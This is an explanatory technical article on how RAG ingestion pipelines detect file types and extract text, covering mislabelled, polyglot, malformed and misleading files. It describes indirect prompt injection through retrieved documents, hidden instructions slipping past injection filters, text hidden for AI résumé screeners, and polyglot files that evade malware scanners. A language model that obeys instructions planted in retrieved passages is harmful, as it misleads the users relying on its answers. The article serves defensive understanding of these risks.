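# File type confusion and parser attacks in document ingestion for retrieval systems

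## What happens to a file before a retrieval system can use it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document collection and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. Companies use RAG to query their own contracts, manuals and reports. The model needs text, but business documents arrive as PDFs, Word files, spreadsheets, emails and scans. Software called an ingestion pipeline receives these files, extracts their text and indexes it for later search.

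Errors in text extraction are hard to spot because, as Liu and Ming (2026) point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, applications do not ordinarily show users the extracted text beside the original document. If the pipeline drops a clause or picks up a sentence that isn't on the page, the answer will be wrong even though the page looks right. Some of these errors begin with file type confusion, where software misidentifies a file's format. Others come from the way a particular program reads a particular file, and an attacker can build a file to cause them.

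*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides a standard RAG system into an offline phase, which processes and stores documents, and an online phase, which runs each time somebody asks a question. Suppose, for example, that a supplier emails a contract as a Word file to a manufacturer whose purchasing staff use a RAG assistant. The contract's footer gives the date on which the quoted prices expire, and its annex is a price list pasted in as a picture.

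### From the inbox to a parser

A contract arrives as a string of bytes with two labels, a filename ending in .docx and a MIME type. The MIME type is a standard label for a file's format, such as application/pdf, and the sender's software usually declares it. A file format is the set of rules for how bytes represent content, such as where the text begins and how the fonts work. The filename and MIME type are both separate from the content, so anyone can change them without changing the document.

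This first step also affects what the system records about the contract's origin. By default, LlamaIndex's *SimpleDirectoryReader*, a file loader from a widely used open-source framework, records each file's path, name, guessed type, size and dates, but not its sender. Unless a developer adds the sender, a stranger's attachment and a colleague's memo have the same kind of record.

Next, a type detector decides the file's format, which determines which programs will receive it. Products differ in how much they rely on the labels. LlamaIndex's loader uses the extension and treats any file it does not recognise as plain text. The open-source library in Unstructured's *Partitioning* guide inspects the bytes and uses the extension only if its inspection tool is missing. If the contract had lost its extension in transit, LlamaIndex's loader would read the compressed data as plain text and return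 gibberish or nothing.

A security scan normally happens around this point. The scanner either blocks the file or lets it through unchanged, and a clean result covers only what the scanner checked for. Malware scanners check for malicious code, so they have nothing to detect in a document that is merely misleading. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) makes this point about Office files.

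The detected type then determines the choice of parser, a program that reads a file according to the rules of a format. Unstructured has a separate function for each family of formats and routes the file to the matching one. A caller who already knows the type can save time by stating it and skipping detection, in which case the caller's label determines the parser.

### From bytes to passages

A text extractor is a parser, or a tool built on one, that outputs the text sent to the index or the model. Extracting text from a Word document takes some work because Word uses a container format, which packages other files. A contract saved in Word, for example, is a ZIP archive in which one file holds the body text and others hold the footers, footnotes, comments and styles.

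Li breaks extraction into three decisions. *Selection* is deciding which parts to read and what to treat as visible, which determines whether the expiry date in the footer survives. *Interpretation* is deciding whether to apply display rules, such as rounding a figure. *Serialization* is deciding how to turn a two-dimensional page layout into a single sequence of text. Extractors handle these decisions differently from one another and from Word.

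Most information about colours, fonts and positions disappears at this stage, but other losses matter more. *Document Retrieval-Aware Chunking (D-RAC)* (Allu, Sivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) reports that conventional extraction frequently destroys reading order, flattens tables and loses the hierarchy of headings. Images may yield no text. Microsoft's Azure AI Search, whose documentation calls this stage "document cracking", leaves image extraction off by default and charges extra for it, so the price list pictured in the annex never becomes text on the default settings.

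The next step is cleaning. The geoscience system in the *GeoGPT-RAG Technical Report* (2025) removes page headers, footers, watermarks and stray whitespace as noise, and discards nearly empty pages. This is sensible for most documents, since a company name repeated on twenty pages only clutters the index. In this contract, however, cleaning could remove the expiry date even if the extractor had kept it. Neither the extractor nor the cleaner would raise an error, because each would have worked as its developers intended.

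The pipeline then splits the text into passages, or chunks, measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It does this partly because the model that handles the next step can take only a limited amount of text, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 512 tokens as the typical limit. The hosted service in OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide uses passages of 800 tokens by default, each overlapping its neighbour by 400. It would split a contract of 12,000 tokens into 29 passages and store nearly all of the text twice. The overlap helps ensure that a sentence cut in half at the end of one passage appears whole in the next. Splitting still loses context, so a passage may state that a limit does not apply to clause 9 without including clause 9.

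Splitting files into chunks also hinders some attackers. *Confundo* (2026), a study of planted text in RAG collections, notes that chunk boundaries often fall in the middle of such text, which makes a search less likely to return it. This protection is unintended, and the study is about ways around it.

An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores the vector with the passage's text and metadata. The system uses the vector only to find the passage. The language model then reads the stored text instead of the original contract, including any errors the extractor made.

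### From the index to an answer

When a buyer asks how long the prices hold, the system converts the question into a vector too and looks for the nearest passages. Matching by meaning can find relevant passages that use different words from the question. In OpenAI's example, the best match for a question about when "we" went to the moon is a sentence about the first lunar landing that shares no words with it. But the search returns only a few passages. OpenAI's default is ten, so with 800-token passages the model receives at most 8,000 tokens from the entire collection, and lower-ranked passages don't affect the answer.

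The software pastes the highest-ranked passages into the prompt, the text the model receives, together with the operator's instructions and the buyer's question. The model can then mistake text in a document for instructions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces many weaknesses of language model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command.

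In a file, prompt injection is outside text that a language model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. NIST's glossary defines *prompt injection* more broadly, as any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input, including what the user types, to a prompt from a more trusted party. Injection through files is indirect. The survey *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) stresses that the hostile instruction enters through the retrieval pipeline while the user's query is innocent, and that the model may treat retrieved passages as trusted context.

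The buyer gets an answer with a citation. According to OpenAI's *File search* guide, the response lists the files it drew on but includes the retrieved passages only if a developer requests them. A buyer who follows the citation will therefore probably check the contract in Word, but any error would be in the extracted text.

### Four kinds of problem file

A *mislabelled file* has a name or declared type that does not match its format. The cause is often mundane. For example, one client program declared a CSV file, which is plain text with commas between the values, to be an Excel workbook, presumably because people often open CSV files in Excel. Unstructured's library relied on the label, treated the file as a workbook and failed. Unstructured's developers, in their note on the *fix*, call the declared type "both unreliable and outside the control of the user".

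A *polyglot file* is valid in two or more formats at once. The supplier's contract is a harmless example. Word opens it as a document, while an archive program opens the same bytes as a ZIP file and lists the parts inside, as the format's designers intended. A polyglot becomes a problem when two programs in one pipeline, such as the scanner and the extractor, treat it as different formats.

A *malformed file* breaks the rules of its format, though some programs may open it anyway. The fault can be as small as a missing entry in the description of a font. Liu and Ming tested PDFs with this defect and found that the page still looked normal to a reader, but some extractors returned Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters instead of the English text.

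The last kind, a *valid but misleading file*, follows its format's standard and has the correct label. Li gives the example of a budget spreadsheet whose total cell stores 1,000,000 under a number format that shows figures in thousands. Excel displays $1,000, but several widely used extractors ignore the format and return 1,000,000. Checking the file's type or its conformity to the standard would not reveal this discrepancy.

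### Silent loss, hidden text and instructions that pass a filter

Liu and Ming describe such failures in terms of completeness and soundness. Let V(D) be the set of claims a person can see in document D, and let Xₑ(D) be the set of claims in the text that extractor e returns. Extraction is *complete* if Xₑ(D) includes every claim in V(D) whose absence would change the task's result. It is *sound* if Xₑ(D) contains no material claim that V(D) lacks or contradicts.

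Silent loss occurs when content is missing from the index and nobody sees an error. The vanished expiry date is one example. Whether anyone notices a loss can depend on the staff as much as on the software. Unstructured returns an empty result for an encrypted email and emits a warning, which helps only if somebody reads it.

Hidden text is a failure of soundness because the extractor returns words that are absent from the human view, meaning what a person sees when they open the file in its usual application with default settings. With the budget spreadsheet, the extractor both adds and loses content, since the model gets a figure no reader saw and never gets the one they did see. *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks on the loading stage, Content Obfuscation and Content Injection, which seem to correspond roughly to losing and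 adding text, respectively.

The third outcome is an instruction that gets past a filter. Many systems screen documents for prompt injection, but they screen the extracted text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) argue in *CrackedPDFs* that the pipeline may have already discarded the best evidence, which is that the sentence was off the page or in invisible type. The filter can then judge only the wording, which may look like ordinary policy language. In their tests, PromptGuard, a classifier for detecting injected instructions, had "low recall" when it received extracted text alone, meaning it missed many or most of the hidden instructions. The test files were computer-generated one-page PDFs, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for the failure rate on real documents.

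All of this can happen without an attacker. Li examined 2,229 real Office files from public collections and found text formatted as hidden in 7% of the Word documents. More than half of the Word documents had a footer, and 71% of the presentations had speaker notes, which a slide show does not display. In 7% of the spreadsheets, a number format made the displayed value materially different from the stored one. An accountant might use such a format to show figures in thousands, and a fraudster might use it to make a model overstate a budget. The extractor would return the same number in both cases. An attacker can choose what to put in a footer, however, whereas an accident removes whatever happens to be there.

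Therefore, a better extractor protects against both, and searching for suspicious features works poorly. According to Li, a detector that flagged speaker notes and footers would flag most benign files.

### Who controls what

Research on these attacks usually assumes the attacker has little power beyond what NIST calls "resource control", the ability to modify documents or web pages that a model will take in while it is running. In the threat models of both Li and Liu and Ming, the attacker supplies a file but cannot change the parser, the operator's prompt or the model, and does not write the user's question. Delivering the file is easy because organisations routinely take in outside documents such as invoices, contracts, compliance submissions and templates from public sites.

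Li narrows the threat model further by requiring the file to be valid and to open normally, which rules out attempts to crash the parser. Liu and Ming also exclude attacks on the extractor's memory. The strings they planted were harmless claims, not commands, so their results bear on whether false content reaches the model but not on whether a model would obey planted commands.

A person who reads the contract and compares it with the assistant's answers has a fair chance of catching a discrepancy. Li sees the greatest risk where one person checks the file and another relies on the answer. Résumé screening already works this way, and some applicants hide text in their résumés that only the AI screener reads. Indexing separates the checker further from those who rely on the answers, since one document can shape the answers that many other users receive. At the manufacturer, a lawyer might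 read the contract in Word, including the expiry date, and approve it. Months later, a buyer might ask the assistant whether the prices still hold and place an order based on the reply, without opening the file.

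## How does software decide what kind of file it has?

Before a parser can open the supplier's contract, the type detector has to identify its format. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Magika*, a Google study of file type detection, that a file's bytes carry no trustworthy mark of their format. The magic number, a byte pattern that marks many formats, can be missing or fake, and so can the filename and the MIME type. Most software therefore combines several clues, and products differ mainly in which clue they check first.

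### Names and declared types

The extension is the easiest clue to check, since the software only has to read the filename. It fails when the name is missing or wrong, and some extensions don't indicate a file type. For example, many of the files people submit to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, end in .file or .virus.

The declared MIME type is often not independent evidence, because the sending program works it out from the file extension, using a table on the sender's computer. The CSV file that Unstructured took for an Excel workbook had a MIME type assigned this way. This is an old mistake. Atlassian reports that versions of Confluence, its company wiki, before 3.5.11 gave uploaded CSV files Excel's MIME type, so the search index sent them to an Excel extractor, which could not read them and logged a warning. NCSA, an American supercomputing centre, recorded the same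 MIME type on CSV files uploaded from Windows machines, and the CSV extractor never ran on them.

MIME type names are also not fully standardized. XML has two valid names, and Markdown's has changed over time. Fratantonio and colleagues found that two versions of the same detection tool gave different MIME types for an ordinary Windows program. A pipeline that checks for an exact match can report a conflict when two names refer to the same file type.

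### Magic numbers

Files in many formats start with a fixed pattern. A GIF image, for example, starts with the characters GIF87a or GIF89a. The Unix command *file* has identified files by their content for more than fifty years, and many other programs use its library, libmagic, to do the same.

Magic numbers work very well for some formats. Fratantonio and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of files given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of files of a type that get the right label):

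F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a detector found every CSV file but also labeled an equal number of other files as CSV, its precision would be 50%, its recall 100% and its F1 score 67%. *file* scored 100% on PDF, PNG and JPEG files.

Short patterns cause false matches. Windows programs begin with the letters MZ, but a text note can begin with them too. In November 2026, the security company OPSWAT fixed a similar error in its scanner. According to OPSWAT's *File Type Module release notes* (2026), the scanner had misidentified arbitrary data as LZMA, a compressed format, and blocked the files because it could not unpack them.

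### The browser standard

Web browsers faced this problem long before retrieval systems did. A web server declares a file's type in a header called Content-Type, and many servers declare the wrong one. Browser makers accommodated these errors by having browsers examine the content too, a practice called content sniffing. They had no common rules, so each company reverse-engineered the others' methods, and browsers classified the same file differently. *MIME Sniffing*, a standard from WHATWG, the group that maintains HTML, defines one algorithm for all browsers.

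The disagreements were dangerous for sites that accept uploads. Suppose a site lets users post pictures and serves them as images, which cannot run code. If a visitor's browser treats one of the pictures as an HTML page, it will run any script inside, and the uploader may be able to steal the visitor's login credentials.

Under the standard, a browser first notes the type the server declared, taking the last Content-Type header if there are several. It ignores the extension of anything fetched over the web because extensions are "unreliable and easily spoofed". It then reads up to 1,445 bytes from the start of the file, stopping earlier if the connection is slow, and compares them with a table of known patterns. Each pattern has a mask that marks which bytes to compare. The mask for WebP images skips four bytes in the middle of the pattern because they vary from file to file.

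Some older installations of the Apache web server wrongly declared unrecognised files to be plain text. The standard also lists the four exact labels this bug produced and has browsers flag them as suspect.

A site can turn off sniffing with the X-Content-Type-Options header, which Microsoft introduced and Hemsley (2012) proposed adding to the standard. When a site sets the header to "nosniff", the browser uses the declared type and refuses to load a file if that type is not the one it expected, according to http.dev's *X-Content-Type-Options*.

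Obeying the declared type suits a browser, where the main danger is that a harmless-looking file could run code. In an ingestion pipeline, the usual danger is that a file goes to the wrong parser, and a pipeline that obeyed every declared type would fail on a mislabelled CSV. Some pipelines do rely on the server's declared type. According to its guide, Unstructured uses the Content-Type header when it fetches a document from a web address, unless the caller specifies a type.

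### Looking inside a container

The contract's opening bytes match the magic number for ZIP, so a detector that checked only those bytes would report an archive. Excel's .xlsx and PowerPoint's .pptx files begin the same way, as do EPUB books, OpenDocument text files, Java programs and Android apps. To tell them apart, the detector has to look at the list of parts inside the archive. The file is a DOCX if the list includes the part that holds a Word document's main text, or an Excel file if it includes a workbook instead.

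Identifying a ZIP-based format requires reading more of the file than checking a magic number does. ZIP keeps its list of contents at the end, and a program that receives a file over a network may not be able to jump ahead to it. In that case, DocWire, a document-processing library, would report Word and OpenDocument files as plain ZIP. Its developers worked around this by searching about the first 4 KB for the headers that ZIP also places before each part, and parsing the whole archive only if that fails. When the search succeeds, the program doesn't have to load a very large file into memory to identify it.

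The older Office formats, .doc, .xls and .ppt, have the same problem with a different container, called OLE or the Compound File Binary Format, which Outlook also uses for saved messages. The first eight bytes identify the container but not which of the four kinds of file is inside. One developer on GitHub concluded that the only accurate methods were to read the entire file or to go by the extension. In *PPT detected as 'application/x-ole-storage'*, also on GitHub, a user describes an .xls file that another library identified only as a generic container. The library recognised the file after the user deleted the confidential data and saved the workbook again.

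### Unstructured's order of checks

In July 2024, while reorganising Unstructured's file type code, the developer scanny (2024) divided detection into three strategies in *rfctr(file): refactor detect_filetype()*. The code tries them in sequence, moving to the next whenever one does not apply or cannot determine the file type. The work uncovered several bugs.

One bug affected old Office files passed to Unstructured as open data streams. Unstructured took .doc, .ppt and .xls files for Outlook messages, and the Outlook parser failed with an error. Unstructured's *fix(file): fix OLE-based file-type auto-detection* attributes the error to libmagic, which had reported only the generic container format. Yet in tests by Fratantonio and colleagues, the *file* command, which uses the same library, scored 100% on old Word documents when they requested a MIME type. The results may differ because a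 program that reads from a stream often passes the library only the beginning of the file.

The developers switched to a library called filetype, which checks bytes at particular positions. It too failed to identify some files, and because Unstructured still treated any unidentified OLE file as an Outlook message, the old error could recur. Unstructured's *fix(file): no default OLE subtype* removed this default and used the file extension instead. The developers acknowledged that this does not work if the filename is missing or has the wrong extension, but expected such cases to be rare. Then the opposite error appeared, when filetype identified an Outlook message as an Excel workbook. Unstructured then changed the detector to examine the container's contents, much as it must for a DOCX.

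Programs that sent newer Office files to Unstructured also sometimes declared a PowerPoint file to be a Word or Excel file, or the reverse. Unstructured's *fix(file): confirm or correct asserted DOCX, PPTX, and XLSX content types* added a check that corrects these swapped labels.

The failure on the mislabelled CSV led to a broader change. According to Unstructured, the code now works in this order:

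1. Inspect the file directly for eight formats: DOC, DOCX, EPUB, ODT, PPT, PPTX, XLS and XLSX. If it is one of them, use that type.
2. Otherwise use the declared type, unless it names one of those eight formats. In that case, discard it.
3. Guess the MIME type.
4. Use the extension.

A CSV labeled as Excel now loses that label at step 2, and two later checks can still identify it correctly. The developers say step 1 is "at least 99.999%" reliable, but their note reports no test to support the figure. For every other format, the caller's label still takes precedence over these later checks, so a PDF that a caller declared to be HTML would go to the HTML parser.

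These fixes help only the systems that install them, and some systems install them late. Airbyte, a company whose software copies data between systems, built its document parsing on Unstructured version 0.10.27, which predates all the 2024 fixes. The change that moves it to version 0.18.32 dates from February 2026. Waskewich (2026), in *fix(cdk): upgrade unstructured from 0.10.27 to 0.18.32*, lists the different detection order among the things that needed attention. After an upgrade like that, the same file may go to a different parser than before.

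### Text files

CSV, HTML, Markdown and source code files are plain text and have no magic number, so a detector has to recognise them by their typical contents. The rules for this are fragile. Unstructured, for example, identifies CSV files by checking up to ten lines to see whether each contains a comma and all have the same number of commas. Unstructured later discovered that an early version of this check compared the first line's count only with itself, so it always found a match. A letter with a comma in each of its first ten lines would have been identified as CSV.

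Fratantonio and colleagues ran *file* on one line of JavaScript, and it reported plain text. When they removed the spaces around an equals sign, it reported JavaScript.

Their comparison of detection tools shows that results are uneven across formats. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for some formats common in document collections. The scores for *file* are for its MIME type output. Exiftool and trid also rely on signatures. A dash means the tool did not support the format.

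| Format | *file* | exiftool | trid | Magika |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DOCX | 99 | 65 | 100 | 99 |
| XLS | 99 | 90 | 91 | 99 |
| ZIP | 56 | 39 | 77 | 99 |
| CSV | 75 | – | – | 99 |
| HTML | 58 | 81 | 73 | 94 |
| Plain text | 15 | 10 | 1 | 84 |

The older tools presumably score low on ZIP because of the container problem. Each time a tool labels a Java program as a plain ZIP file, its precision on ZIP falls.

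### Magika

The last column of the table is for Magika, a small neural network that Google trained to detect file types instead of writing rules for each format. It learned to distinguish 113 types by training on 24 million files from VirusTotal and the code-sharing site GitHub.

Magika trims blank space from both ends of a file and then reads 512 bytes from the beginning, 512 from the middle and 512 from the end. It therefore takes nearly the same time on a one-page letter as on a huge archive. It does not unpack a DOCX, which is a ZIP file, but the final 512 bytes probably help identify one because they are likely to include part of the ZIP's list of contents.

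The network gives each type a probability, and Magika reports the most probable type among those that exceed their own thresholds. Its developers set a separate threshold for each type because they found that a probability of 0.80 was good evidence that a file was HTML, but the same cut-off worked poorly for PDF. For each type, they chose the threshold that gave the most recall at 99% precision. If no type qualifies, Magika reports generic text or unknown data, depending on its best guess. Suppose the threshold for HTML is 0.80 and Magika gives a web page a 0.70 probability of being HTML. It would call the page generic text, and a pipeline that trusted the answer would index the page with its markup. Very small files, under about 100 bytes, often get a generic label.

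Magika's F1 score averaged 99% on 1.2 million test files. The best older tool, *file*, averaged 88% on the types it supports. Magika took about 6 milliseconds per file in bulk, compared with less than 1 for *file*, but a pipeline spends far more time extracting text.

The 99% is an average over a test set in which nearly every type had the same number of files, so a company that receives mostly PDFs and web pages would see a different figure. It also describes ordinary files, because Fratantonio and colleagues left out any VirusTotal file that an antivirus engine had flagged, as its type was more likely to be disguised. They accept that an attacker might fool the network or give it a polyglot, for which it would output only one type.

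Google's *Magika* page reports that the current version was trained and tested on about 100 million files of more than 200 types, with average precision and recall of about 99% on the company's own test set. Users can now choose how cautious it should be, from a high-confidence mode to a best guess. Google uses Magika to send files in Gmail, Drive and Safe Browsing to the right scanners, and it processes hundreds of billions of files a week. The 2024 study estimated that in Gmail alone, Magika sent several million files a day to Office malware scanners that would not have received them if Gmail had relied on extensions or older detectors.

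*Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (Nandan, Brautbar and Raff, September 2026) reports much lower scores for Magika on text. The researchers, from the security company CrowdStrike, compared Magika 1.0.1 with Labeler, a network they had built for text files only. Labeler reads up to 4 KB from each end of a file and splits the text into words and symbols. It keeps punctuation, which language software often discards but which helps distinguish text formats. On 54 types, mostly programming languages, Labeler's average F1 score was 0.98 and Magika's was 0.91. Labeler was also almost four times as fast.

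The gaps were widest on some of the formats that matter most to a document collection. Labeler outscored Magika by 0.94 to 0.63 on HTML, 0.94 to 0.84 on CSV and 0.79 to 0.31 on plain text. But Labeler had the advantage of being trained on files from the same collection of open-source code as the test files. The correct answers for plain text were also debatable, since many .txt files in software projects contain code or commands. Labeler doesn't cover Markdown, on which Magika scored 92% in Google's 2024 test.

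Magika scored 94% on HTML in Google's test and 63% in CrowdStrike's. The tests used different versions of Magika, but the choice of files probably explains much of the gap. Neither test used the sort of documents that a purchasing department receives. Anyone who needs to know how a detector will perform on their own files has to test it on those files.

Many mistakes in identifying text files do no harm to retrieval. Unstructured processes Python, Java and several other kinds of code with the same function it uses for plain text, so confusing them changes nothing. Mistaking HTML for plain text is worse because the tags and scripts end up in the passages.

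### How MarkItDown picks a converter

Extraction tools have begun to include Magika. Apache Tika, a toolkit for extracting text and metadata, gives every detector the file's bytes and details such as its name through a common interface, according to its *Content Detection* guide. Nandan and colleagues note that Magika is now one of the available detectors. MarkItDown, Microsoft's open-source program for converting documents into Markdown for language models, also includes Magika. MarkItDown had about 7.7 million downloads in a month, according to a June 2026 listing by ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

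MarkItDown's source code shows that it makes two guesses about a file's type. The first comes from the labels: the filename, the extension and, for a web page, the Content-Type header. If only the extension or only the MIME type is available, MarkItDown infers the other. The second guess comes from Magika. If the two guesses match, MarkItDown merges them. If they differ, it keeps both and tries the one from the labels first. The comparison is literal, so XML's two valid MIME types would count as a mismatch.

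MarkItDown then goes through its converters, each of which handles one kind of file. Specific converters, such as those for Word and PDF, come before the general ones for plain text, HTML and ZIP. Each converter checks the current guess and either accepts or declines the file. If a converter accepts the file but fails with an error, MarkItDown records the error and tries the next one. The first converter to finish without an error supplies the text. If none succeeds with the first guess, MarkItDown goes through them again with the second, and finally with no guess.

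This design handles a wrong label well if the label leads to an error. If a CSV arrived with only an Excel label, the Excel converter would probably fail, and MarkItDown would then try Magika's guess. The bigger problem is a wrong converter that succeeds. If someone saved a web page with a name ending in .txt, Magika might correctly identify it as HTML, but MarkItDown would try the plain-text label first. The plain-text converter can read any text, so it would return the page with all its tags, and MarkItDown would never use Magika's guess.

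Trusting the label first seems to be deliberate. A sample converter in MarkItDown's *StreamInfo* guide checks the extension first, with a comment describing it as "most reliable", the opposite of WHATWG's view. But the two projects deal with different files. A browser has to expect hostile websites, whereas a developer converting a folder of the company's own reports can usually trust their names. Trusting names is less safe for a RAG system that takes attachments from strangers.

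MarkItDown's detection also depends on which version of Magika it installs. MarkItDown 0.1.6, released in May 2026 and the latest version in the June listing, requires a 0.6 release of Magika, according to the package details published by MarkItDown's developer, Adam Fourney. Installing it therefore does not install Magika 1.0.1, the version CrowdStrike tested.

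## Can a file pass for a type it is not, or be two types at once?

Most detection errors are accidents, but someone who knows which clues a detector checks can cause one on purpose. In 2009, Adam Barth, Juan Caballero and Dawn Song demonstrated this with the kind of website that conferences use to collect and review papers. An author could upload a file that the site accepted as a paper but that a browser, after sniffing the content, treated as a web page. When a reviewer opened the file, a script in it could submit a glowing review of the paper.

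The site and the browser followed reasonable but different rules. Barth wrote on a web standards mailing list that year that many open-source applications, including Wikipedia's, inspected uploads themselves, and that a mismatch between their inspection and the browser's often led to an exploitable flaw. *Content-Type Processing Model* (Barth and Hickson, 2009), a forerunner of the WHATWG standard, advised browsers to avoid sniffing whenever possible.

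The conference software HotCRP had a related flaw as recently as January 2026. It normally lets a browser display only five document types that its developers consider safe, including PDFs and plain text, and makes it download the rest. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-5496 · Hotcrp · Hotcrp* (2026) describes versions in which a link could request any uploaded document for display, so clicking it might run a script inside the document.

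The 2016 article *Content Sniffing with Comma Chameleon* calls sniffing attacks "closely related to polyglots", but the disguised file in a sniffing attack has only one real format, which a detector mistakes for another. A polyglot has two real formats, so a detector that reports either one is correct but misses part of what the file can do.

### Scanners that stop at the first match

Like the conference site, a malware scanner has to predict how another program will treat a file. *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) describes the usual sequence. The scanner infers the file's type, parses the file by the rules for that type, and then looks only for viruses known to infect that type, because checking every file for every virus would take too long. If the scanner gets the type wrong, it may look for the wrong viruses or fail to unpack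 an archive that contains a virus.

Jana and Shmatikov called attacks on this first step *chameleon attacks*. Their other class, *werewolf attacks*, exploits differences in how two programs parse a file.

They used ClamAV, an open-source scanner, to explain how a chameleon attack works. The version they studied compared the first 1,024 bytes of a file with a list of magic numbers in a fixed order and stopped at the first match, even if the file also matched a later entry. A disguise therefore worked if one file could contain the markers of both formats, the false format came first on ClamAV's list, and the program on the victim's computer still opened the file. Twelve pairs of formats met these conditions. ClamAV also skipped some audio and video formats because no major virus affected them, so it did not scan files that it mistook for one of those formats.

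The researchers tested 45 attacks, 21 of them chameleons, on 36 antivirus scanners, using primitive viruses that the scanners could already detect. An attack counted as a success only if the scanner detected the virus in the original file but missed it in the altered one, and the target program could still process the altered file. All 36 scanners were vulnerable to both classes of attack.

The attacks varied widely in how many scanners they fooled. One chameleon attack, on a compressed archive, fooled almost all of the 36 scanners, but none of the other chameleon attacks fooled more than 16. The two that disguised old-format Word documents fooled only one and two scanners. When a file was valid in two archive formats, 20 scanners missed the virus in it. Two chameleon attacks and one werewolf attack also got past Gmail's scanner, although the researchers did not know which product Gmail was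 using.

The scanners in the test date from around 2011, so the numbers are a poor guide to current products. But scanners may still stop checking a file once they have matched it to one format. Bridges and colleagues (2020) gave four leading commercial security tools 199 files that were valid both as JPEG images and as malicious Java programs, and the tools detected none of them. Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Where the Polyglots Are*, suggest that the tools treated the files as images and never examined the Java part, though they acknowledge they cannot prove this because the products' workings are secret.

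The same thing can happen with documents. *A dangerous matryoshka*, by the security company Kaspersky, says that most security products ignore a file's extension and look at its beginning. It describes a PDF with a Word extension that such products analysed as a harmless PDF, although the file also contained a malicious macro, a small program that runs inside Word. Products vary, so Kaspersky advises companies to read the vendor's documentation or run a controlled test.

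### Why two formats fit in one file

Most parsers look for the parts of a file they need and ignore the rest, so the ignored bytes can contain a second format.

A file can be two types at once partly because some formats don't have to start at the beginning of the file. A ZIP file's list of contents is at the end, so a program can find it whatever the file begins with. Programs that read RAR, another archive format, skip forward until they find a RAR header. Other programs stop reading once they have what they need and ignore any data after that point. Many formats also allow comments, which parsers skip, or contain padding, unused space that keeps the parts aligned. Programs that run scripts can be even more tolerant. The interpreter for PHP, a programming language for websites, skips everything until it finds PHP code.

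Ange Albertini, a researcher who specialises in unusual files, divided polyglots into four types according to where the second file goes:

- In a *stack*, the second file follows the end of the first.
- In a *parasite*, the second file sits inside a comment in the first.
- In a *zipper*, each file sits inside the other's comments.
- In a *cavity*, the second file occupies padding in the first.

Stacks are the simplest. The attacks that Koch and colleagues set out to imitate were either stacks or parasites. Only a few of the format pairs they tried could form a zipper or a cavity.

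The tolerance that makes polyglots possible often has a good purpose. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, is flexible so that hospital staff can keep several kinds of image in one file for a patient. One pathology researcher has proposed polyglots that are valid as both DICOM and the older image format TIFF, so that legacy software could open scanned microscope slides. A rule that rejected every polyglot would also reject these slide files.

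In principle, format designers could prevent a file from belonging to two formats by requiring every format to have its own magic number in the same place, since two different numbers cannot occupy the same bytes. Koch and colleagues consider this impractical for existing formats because it would make an enormous number of old files invalid. They recommend it for new formats, along with leaving no optional space where extra data could go.

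### Polyglots in real attacks

*On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (Koch, Oesch and colleagues, 2025) reports the first published survey of how often criminals use polyglots. Between November 2022 and January 2023, the researchers searched public reports of cyberattacks and found 15 attack chains, meaning sequences of steps that lead to an infection, that used a polyglot. They also obtained 30 of the files. The true number of attack chains is probably higher, since many reports describe such files without calling them polyglots, and attacks that nobody noticed would not be reported.

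In one case, criminals spreading IcedID, a program that steals banking details, sent a file that opened as an ordinary help document. While the victim looked at the help window, another Windows program read the same file as a script and started the malware. A group linked to North Korea's Lazarus hackers hid a script in a picture. In three samples, attackers had attached a Java program to a signed Windows installer. The signature still appeared valid because of a Windows flaw that went unpatched for at least two years.

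In the sample list from Koch and colleagues' 2024 version, 16 of the 30 files looked like images. Websites that accept uploads usually accept images, and the researchers suspect that images get less scrutiny. The hidden part was code or an archive in all 30 files. None combined two ordinary document formats, though the researchers also list pairings of PDFs with scripts and archives.

Attackers were still using the technique in 2026. Sansec's *PolyShell* (2026) describes a flaw in Magento and Adobe Commerce, two versions of a widely used online shop program, that let anyone upload code disguised as an image. Sansec, a company that investigates attacks on online shops, observed attacks on 79.5% of all stores using the software, although these attacks did not necessarily succeed. Whether the code could run depended on the shop's server configuration. ThaiCERT's *“PolyShell” Vulnerability in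 Magento and Adobe Commerce Allows Unauthenticated Malicious File Uploads* (2026) warns that a file that does nothing at first may stay on the server, where attackers could use it if the configuration later changes.

### Detecting the second format

An ordinary type detector is poor at finding polyglots because it is designed to report only one type. Koch and colleagues found that the *file* command was extremely accurate at identifying the first format in a polyglot but bad at detecting that there was another. How much a polyglot detector needs to report depends on its use. An upload site that wants only genuine images needs to know whether a file has more than one format, while a company that wants to send the file to every relevant scanner needs to know which formats it has.

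To test both, the researchers wrote a program that combined harmless files in the ways they had seen in attacks. They have not released it because criminals could use it. They compared existing tools on their collection. PolyFile, which the security company Trail of Bits developed with US defence funding, was best at telling whether a file was a polyglot, with an F1 score of 93.32%. Polydet was best at naming every format, with 83.74%. The tools' errors on the first question were mostly missed polyglots, with far fewer false alarms.

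The researchers' detector, PolyConv, scored 99.20% and 99.47% on the two questions. They adapted it from MalConv, a neural network that detects malware from a file's raw bytes. PolyConv examines the file in much smaller steps so that it can detect a short script inside a large picture. MalConv did almost as well once the researchers had retrained it to detect polyglots.

These scores should be read with care because about 96% of the 223,084 test files were polyglots. If the yes-or-no scores cover the whole test set, a program that always answered "polyglot" would have scored about 98%, higher than any of the existing tools. Polyglots are rare in a company's incoming mail. If one file in 10,000 were a polyglot and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary files, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every polyglot it found. The test is good evidence that PolyConv misses fewer polyglots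 than the older tools, but a company would need to run PolyConv on its own files to learn how many legitimate documents it would wrongly flag.

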